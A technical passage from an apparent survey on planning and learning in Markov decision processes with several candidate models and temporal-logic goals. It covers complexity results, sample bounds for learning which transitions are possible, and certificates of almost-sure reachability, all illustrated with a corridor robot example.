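If the wrong door leads to the Pit, the left door leads to "won" in the model Left and to "lost" in the model Right. Step 2 deletes both door actions because each may lead to "lost" in one model. If the robot can't listen, it has no remaining action in the Corridor. If it can listen, it can do so forever but can no longer make a delivery, so the next round deletes the Corridor anyway. This calculation doesn't use the numbers 0.6 and 0.4.

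In each model, some policy wins almost surely without leaving the remaining states. A single policy can win from these states by trying those policies in turn. The agent follows one model's policy for as many steps as there are states, then checks whether the run has entered an end component in which that policy wins. If it has, the agent stays with that policy. Otherwise, it moves on to the next model's policy, returning to the first after the last. Each time the true model's turn comes, the agent has at least some fixed positive chance of entering a winning end component, so with probability one it eventually stays with one policy.

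The agent may settle on the policy for Left in an end component when Right is the true model. If the policy can cause a transition in Right that is impossible in Left, the agent will almost surely take it eventually. That transition is revealing, and it leads to "won" because step 2 has removed every action that may lead to "lost". If there is no such transition, the two models have the same supports inside the component under this policy, so the policy also wins in Right by the result for same-support models.

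### The cost of many models

For two models, Raskin and Sankur solve almost-sure reachability, safety and parity in polynomial time. The recursive algorithm also takes polynomial time for any fixed number of models. A list of k models has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, so the time can grow exponentially with k. Memory use doesn't have to grow exponentially, because each recursive call removes at least one model, so at most k calls are open at once, and the program can recompute results instead of storing them.

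The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues showed in 2023 that almost-sure reachability with many models is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PSPACE.

The proof translates logical formulas into lists of models. For example, in the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", a coin toss sets x, and the agent then sets y. Each of the two clauses has its own model, in which the run reaches the target exactly when that clause is true. The agent doesn't know which model it is in, so it has to make both clauses true, which it can do by setting y to the opposite of x. In general, a winning policy exists exactly when the formula is true, and deciding the truth of such formulas is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

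Writing down a winning policy can take more space than deciding that one exists. Suppose a safe has one of 20 possible codes, arranged in ten pairs, and a robot may try ten codes. Before it starts, it gets one clue for each pair, ruling out one of the two codes. The clue never rules out the correct code, and if neither code is correct, a coin toss decides which one is ruled out. The robot can then try all ten remaining codes, but it must remember which code remains in each pair, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states. Van der Vegt and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that 2n models can require 2ⁿ memory states.

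They also wrote a program that explores only some of the combinations of a state and a set J. A policy that wins for a set of models also wins for every subset, so the program only has to store the largest winning sets for each state. With limits of 30 minutes and 32 gigabytes, the program was faster on almost all benchmarks than a method for general POMDPs that tracks the agent's beliefs.

In 2024, *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives* extended the PSPACE bound to Rabin objectives, another standard form for omega-regular goals. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs (B, C) of state sets. A run satisfies the objective if, for at least one pair, it eventually stays in B and visits C infinitely often. The usual method for a single MDP finds the states from which the agent can satisfy one particular pair, then checks whether the agent can reach them.

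This method can fail with several models. Suppose the robot parks for good once it reaches the Dock, and its goal is to end up staying in either the Corridor or the Dock. If the robot keeps pushing, it achieves this almost surely whether the door is jammed or works half the time. But it can't commit to the Corridor, because the door may open, or to the Dock, because the door may be jammed. The 2024 algorithm avoids the problem by treating each set J separately. While both models remain possible, it counts the door opening as a win, so the robot can commit to the Corridor.

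### Winning with a small error

For limit-sure goals, the agent may also act on strong evidence. Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether the agent can win a parity objective limit-surely is PSPACE-complete, and that it takes polynomial time for any fixed number of models. Their algorithm again begins with the revealing transitions, then looks for two ways to discard models with only a small chance of error.

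One way to tell the models apart is sampling. If a set of states and actions is an end component in every model, but one of its transitions has different probabilities in different models, the agent can stay there and observe that transition as often as it likes, as the robot does when it listens. The observed frequencies separate the models into two groups, and the agent wins limit-surely from the component exactly when it can do so for each group separately.

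The other is to act as if one model, e, is true. The agent chooses an e in which it can win almost surely without leaving the states from which it could still win limit-surely in all the other models. It plays to win in e for a long time. If the run hasn't settled into a winning end component by then, e is almost certainly not the true model, and the agent continues with the remaining models.

This is how the robot dealt with the jammed door. It first bet on the slippery-floor model by pushing, which does no harm if the door is jammed. Betting first on the jammed-door model would have meant rushing, which may end in the Pit if the floor is slippery. The order of the bets can therefore matter, and with many models, finding a good order is part of the difficulty.

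### Success probabilities below one

For some lists of models, the agent can win neither almost surely nor limit-surely. We can then look for the policy with the best worst-case probability of winning. In the deadly two-door problem without listening, a robot that always picks the same door has a worst-case probability of zero, and tossing a coin raises this to one half. The robot therefore needs to randomise to get the best worst-case probability, although Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an agent never needs to randomise to win almost surely or limit-surely.

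Their 2025 paper also gives an algorithm for approximating the best worst-case probability with any number of models, but it needs doubly exponential space. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) reduces this to exponential space, and to polynomial space if the probabilities in the input are written in unary, where a number's length is proportional to its size.

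Bordais and Raskin begin with an easier problem in which each model has a known prior probability of being true. After each transition, the algorithm updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. When a model's probability becomes very small, the algorithm drops it, which changes the answer by at most that model's probability. They prove that if the run often uses actions on which the models differ, at least one model's probability very likely becomes small. The algorithm therefore only has to look a bounded number of such actions ahead before it can drop a model.

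They prove that the best worst-case probability equals the lowest value that the best average probability takes over all priors. Suppose the robot may listen only once. If Left has prior probability b, the robot succeeds with probability b by always going left, 1−b by always going right, or 0.6 by following the answer. The best of these is never below 0.6, and it equals 0.6 when b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The best worst-case probability is also 0.6, because following the answer succeeds with that probability in both models. Small changes in the prior have little effect on the best average, so an algorithm can check a fine grid of priors and take the lowest result.

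The table compares these problems with the corresponding ones for general POMDPs, in which information about the hidden state can become outdated.

| Problem | Fixed number of models | Any number of models | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure reachability | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | exponential time |
| Almost-sure parity | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Limit-sure parity | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
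| Approximate best probability | NP-hard, even for two | exponential space | undecidable |

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and Suilen, 2026) studies agents that know neither the model nor the state. Maximising the worst-case reward over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete in general, but NP-complete if the agent observes nothing or if the POMDPs are deterministic.

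### When the supports agree

If all the models have the same supports, there are no revealing transitions, so the recursive algorithm never calls itself. It gives the same result as it would for any one of the models alone. Because a finite-memory policy that wins in one model also wins in the others, the agent doesn't need to find out which model is true.

Almost-sure and limit-sure winning also become equivalent. If the agent can win limit-surely in all the models, it can win almost surely in any one of them, since the two notions coincide in a single finite MDP. A finite-memory policy that wins almost surely in one model also does so in the others.

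A long list of models may contain only a few different supports. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for almost-sure parity objectives, it is enough to keep one model for each support. In the original Corridor with "push" and "rush", each of p and ε can be zero, one or strictly in between, so pairs of estimates from a thousand engineers leave at most nine models to keep.

For limit-sure objectives, dropping models in this way can give the wrong answer. We can add a third model to the example of the robot that listens at two deadly doors. In this model, the left door is correct, but the robot hears "left" with probability 0.4. The model has the same supports as Left. If we drop it, the robot can win limit-surely, as before. But listening can't distinguish the third model from Right, because the answers have the same probabilities in both. These two models require different doors, so if the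 third model may be true, every policy fails with probability at least one half in one of them.

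## Learning from samples which transitions are possible

The third engineer thinks that a rush never ends in the Pit. To test this, the engineers let the robot rush repeatedly, and they lift it out whenever it falls. If the sensors work, a single fall proves the third engineer wrong, but no number of safe rushes can prove the claim, because they could also occur with any positive ε below one.

Data can therefore show that a transition is possible, but never that it is impossible. This is a problem for an agent that has to learn the supports from samples before planning with them.

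### Two models that look alike for a long time

Yang and colleagues use a pair of models to show how serious the problem is. A robot version of their pair uses the earlier models Left and Right in which the wrong door leads to the Pit, but makes both doors stiff. Each try opens the chosen door with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the Corridor. The goal is F Dock, and in each model the robot achieves it with probability one by always trying the correct door.

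Until a door opens, the two models produce the same observations. The probability that N tries open at least one door is at most

1 − (1−p)^N.

If each try opens a door with probability p = 0.001, the door opens within a hundred tries with probability less than 0.1. For any fixed number of tries N, that probability tends to zero as p does.

If no door has opened, the learner has to pick a policy without any evidence. As before, any policy's probabilities of success in Left and Right add up to at most one, so no policy can be close to optimal in both models. In at least one of them, the learner therefore picks a bad policy with probability at least ½(1−p)^N. To keep this below an allowed failure probability δ (in this section, δ is a number and not a distribution), it needs

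N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 samples for p = 0.01 and 2.3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. It grows without limit as p tends to zero, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p. The argument still holds if the learner can place the robot in any state.

The two models have different supports, so a learner that knew the supports would need no samples at all.

### Goals that a finite horizon decides

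Learning theory has a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any κ and δ, the learner must return a policy within κ of the best possible value with probability at least 1−δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/κ, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a number H such that the first H steps of every run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the Dock within ten steps" meets this condition, but F Dock, G ¬Pit, GF Dock and FG Dock do not.

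Goals with a finite horizon H are learnable because a very rare transition is unlikely to occur within H steps, so a learner that misses it loses little. Bian and Abate's bound for the first k steps reflects the same idea.

For all other goals, the proof adapts the pair of models. If no finite horizon decides a goal, some pattern of labels gives one verdict when repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions the run can still continue in a way that gives the opposite verdict. For GF Dock, the pattern can be a lap with a delivery, and the other continuation is a fall into the Pit. In the adapted models, the run repeats the pattern until a rare transition occurs. Depending on the agent's action, this transition leads either to more repetitions of the pattern or to the other continuation, so choosing the right action is as hard as choosing the right door.

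Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for safety. Suppose the robot starts in one room and may move to a second room for good. In one model, the first room's floor is sound and the second's gives way with a tiny probability at each step. In the other, the floors are swapped. To avoid ever falling, the robot must almost always stay put in the first model and move in the second, but it may take arbitrarily many steps to see a floor give way. No learner therefore has a PAC guarantee for all safety goals. This theorem shows that at least one safety goal is unlearnable, while the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each LTL formula separately.

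Alur and colleagues also explain why this difficulty does not arise with discounted rewards. A small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted reward only slightly, so an optimal policy for a good estimate of the model is nearly optimal in the true model, whereas such a policy for a safety goal can be worthless there.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm from earlier work on LTL goals, using a grid world and the two-door problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a good policy kept rising as the transitions that depend on p became harder to observe. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell when to stop sampling.

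### Knowing the graph or a smallest probability

These results leave open what a learner can do with additional knowledge. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an algorithm with a PAC guarantee, but the number of samples it needs also depends on a finite time horizon. The algorithm also requires the graph of possible transitions, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. With this graph, an agent can decide without samples whether it can achieve a goal with probability one and, if so, compute a policy that does. It needs samples only to find the best policy when no policy achieves the goal with probability one.

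A weaker assumption is a known p_min, the lower bound on positive transition probabilities from before. If a transition is possible, n samples of its state and action all miss it with probability at most (1−p_min)ⁿ. This is at most δ if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p_min).

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so 299 samples are enough. If the robot rushes 299 times without falling, the engineers can remove the Pit from the support of "rush". If a fall were possible, the probability of seeing none in 299 rushes would be at most five percent.

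This count is for a single transition. To find every transition with probability 1−δ, we can divide δ by the number of possible transitions. Since an action has at most 1/p_min possible next states, a model with 1,000 pairs of state and action has at most 100,000 possible transitions when p_min = 0.01. The count then rises from 299 to 1,444 samples per pair. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 samples to estimate a single probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence.

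The agent must also reach the states it wants to sample. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use p_min to learn the graph from runs that start in a fixed initial state. They then build the product with an automaton, find its end components, and learn to reach the winning ones while avoiding the others. They measure the learner by its regret, the sum over all attempts of the gap between the best probability of success and that of the policy used. After K attempts, the regret is roughly proportional to √K, so the average gap tends to zero.

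Their test for winning end components is too strict because it checks each maximal end component only as a whole. In the earlier example of parking at the Dock, it would wrongly reject the delivery loop. The recursive search WINS corrects this without further samples.

In this algorithm, the agent also returns to its initial state after entering a losing component. A robot can't do this if nobody can lift it out of the Pit. If ε = 0.01, a series of 299 rushes ends in the Pit with probability 0.95, so rushing often enough to detect the danger reliably will very likely destroy the robot.

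### Is a known p_min a mild assumption?

Akshay and colleagues call a known p_min a mild restriction because it concerns only transitions that exist. A finite model always has a smallest positive transition probability, but the learner needs to know a lower bound on it.

Setting p_min to 0.01 assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If ε is actually 10⁻⁶, the robot passes the test of 299 rushes with probability 0.9997. The engineers then remove the edge to the Pit and may choose "always rush", which ends in the Pit with probability one. The five percent error rate doesn't cover this mistake because it holds only if p_min is correct.

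A smaller p_min is safer but needs more samples. For δ = 0.05, the test needs about 3/p_min samples, so p_min = 10⁻⁶ requires about three million rushes. At one lap per minute, collecting them takes more than five and a half years.

The assumption is reasonable if people designed the source of randomness. If a simulator picks each outcome from a list of 1,000 equally likely entries, p_min = 0.001 follows from the program. For a real floor, p_min is a judgement about events that perhaps nobody has seen, as is the third engineer's claim that ε = 0.

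### Knowing how soon runs settle

Perez and colleagues use a different parameter, the ε-recurrence time. (We write their allowed error ε as κ, because ε already stands for the chance of a fall.) For a Markov chain, this time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−κ, a run visits every state of some bottom component twice within T steps. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies.

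Suppose p = 0.5, κ = 0.05 and the robot starts at the Depot. "Always push" has a recurrence time of 11 steps. Under "always rush" with a positive ε, the only bottom component is the Pit, so the robot has to fall before the run settles. The recurrence time of the whole model therefore depends strongly on ε:

| ε | Recurrence time of the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 steps |
| 0.01 | 897 steps |
| 10⁻⁶ | about nine million steps |

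A user who tells the algorithm that T is at most 897 rules out any positive ε much smaller than 0.01. Like p_min, this bound on the recurrence time gives the algorithm information about rare transitions that it cannot get from the samples.

It can be much less pessimistic than p_min, however. Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(κ/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the robot's four states and p_min = 0.01, this bound is about three billion steps, while the true value is 897.

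Their algorithm keeps a model of what it has seen and assumes any action it has not tried often enough leads to certain success. This assumption makes the agent explore. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for its model, follows it for T steps from the initial state, and updates the model. It stops when it has tried every action often enough in every state its policy can reach within T steps. With probability at least 1−δ, the final policy is within 6κ of optimal. The number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9κ from optimal is at most of order |S|³|A|T³/κ⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

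In one test, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid without entering a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theory requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair. The program took about 40 minutes, and every run Perez and colleagues observed produced an optimal policy. They suspect far fewer samples would be enough.

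### Guarantees in the limit and discounted goals

A learner doesn't need to know p_min if it only has to be right eventually. The learner in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works in stages. In stage k, it guesses that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with failure probability at most 1/2ᵏ.

From some stage on, the guess is no larger than the true smallest probability, so the guarantee for each of those stages holds. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many stages fail. Because there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the allowed error is below this gap, any such policy within that error of the best value must be optimal. The learner therefore almost surely produces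 only optimal policies after some stage.

The user can't tell from the samples when the learner has reached that stage. If ε = 10⁻⁶, the guess for p_min first drops below ε in stage 20, and until then the learner may keep recommending "always rush". On nine standard benchmarks, the policies of Palasamudram and colleagues stopped improving after a median of two stages. This is encouraging for similar models, but the wait could be much longer in a model where success depends on a rarer transition.

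Another approach is to change the goal. In the geometric version of LTL that Littman and colleagues propose, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. Suppose "always" expires with probability 10⁻⁴ in each step, so that it lasts 10,000 steps on average. A rushing robot with ε = 10⁻⁶ then has a probability of only about 0.003 of falling before the operator expires. The learner no longer has to find such a rare transition, because it hardly affects the result. But the robot can score about 0.997 with a policy that fails the original goal with probability one.

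Some methods translate LTL goals into discounted rewards and raise the discount factor towards one to recover the original goal. Alur and colleagues point out that the discount factor needed depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

### Certifying a given policy

Akshay and colleagues ask whether samples can at least confirm that a given policy reaches a target with probability one. When the model is known, a ranking supermartingale can prove this. It is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to each state, such that for some constant c > 0 and every state s outside the target,

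V(s) ≥ (the expected value of V after one step from s) + c.

On average, V falls by at least c in each step until the run reaches the target. Since V can't become negative, the expected number of steps from state s to the target is at most V(s)/c, so the run reaches the target almost surely. Conversely, if a policy in a finite model reaches the target almost surely from every state, the expected number of steps to the target is a ranking supermartingale with c = 1.

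For a robot that always pushes with p = 0.5, this gives V(Dock) = 0, V(Corridor) = 2 and V(Depot) = 3. We have to leave the Pit out of the model because V must fall at every state outside the target, even states the policy never visits.

Without further knowledge, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to check such a certificate. Consider the certificate V(Dock) = 0, V(Corridor) = 1 and V(Depot) = 2. It is valid with c = p for every positive p, but invalid if the door is jammed. If p is small enough, N failed pushes in a row are almost as likely with a stiff door as with a jammed one. A checker that correctly rejects the certificate for the jammed door will therefore usually reject it for the stiff door too.

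Akshay and colleagues also prove that a certificate cannot be learned without further knowledge. They argue that the learner can't produce one before seeing the decisive transition. This step has a gap, because a learner could guess the certificate 0, 1, 2, which is correct for every positive p.

Suppose there are two models in which a robot in room A or B stays where it is at each step unless a rare transition occurs. In the first model, the rare transitions lead from A to B and from B to the Dock, so a certificate V needs V(A) > V(B). In the second, they lead from B to A and from A to the Dock, so it needs V(B) > V(A). Until the learner sees a rare transition, any guess is wrong in at least one of the models.

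### Carrying a certificate to the true model

With a known p_min, the learner can estimate the model, compute the expected number of steps to the target in it, and use the result as a certificate for the true model. Let B be the largest of these expected numbers, and let η be the sum of the absolute errors in all the estimated transition probabilities. These errors change the expected value of V after one step by at most Bη. In the estimated model V falls by one per step on average, so in the true model it falls by at least 1 − Bη. The certificate therefore remains valid if

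η < 1/B.

If D is the greatest graph distance to the target, it is enough that η < (p_min/2)^D / D. Halving p_min allows for estimated probabilities that are lower than the true ones. The number of samples in the resulting guarantee grows exponentially with D, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this growth is necessary.

They tried the condition on seven models. In each case they computed V for one model and then changed its transition probabilities slightly to get the "true" model, so the tests don't involve learning from samples.

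| Model | η | B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle, one forward probability 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Model without long cycles | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain with a backward drift | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
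| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

The certificate stayed valid in all seven models, although the condition failed in three. The condition multiplies the total error by the largest value of V, so a single slow part of the model can make it fail.

But a small error in a probability can invalidate a certificate. In the earlier example of five doors in a row, a failed push sends the robot back to the first door. V, the expected number of pushes remaining, is 111,110 at the first door and 100,000 at the last. If the last door actually opens with probability 0.0999 instead of 0.1, the expected value of V after a push there is 0.9001 × 111,110, or about 100,010. V therefore rises on average and the certificate is invalid, even though the robot still reaches the Dock with probability one.

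### A certificate that uses only the graph

The graph distance to the target gives a certificate that doesn't depend on the probabilities. The distances from the five doors are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each door has a possible transition to a state with a smaller distance. By the earlier argument with blocks, the robot reaches the target with probability one if the distance from every state is finite. The distances remain a valid certificate if the last door opens with probability 0.0999 or any other positive probability.

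Samples can prove that such a certificate is correct. Once the engineers have seen each of the five doors open, they know that the robot can reach the Dock from every state. Unseen transitions can't invalidate the proof if they lead to states already in the model, because adding edges between winning states never harms a reachability goal. The proof doesn't require p_min, which the engineers need only to plan how many pushes to allow.

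With p_min = 0.1, 44 pushes at each door, or 220 in total, are enough to see all five doors open with probability at least 0.95. For the certificate based on expected times, the general condition requires η below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one probability that accurately with 95 percent confidence takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples. But this certificate also bounds the expected number of pushes, which the graph distances alone do not.

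The proof by graph distance works only if every state in the model can reach the target. If the Pit is in the model, the engineers also have to show that a push can't lead there. They can't rule that out just by observing safe pushes, however many they see, without an assumption such as a known p_min or knowledge of how the Corridor is built.
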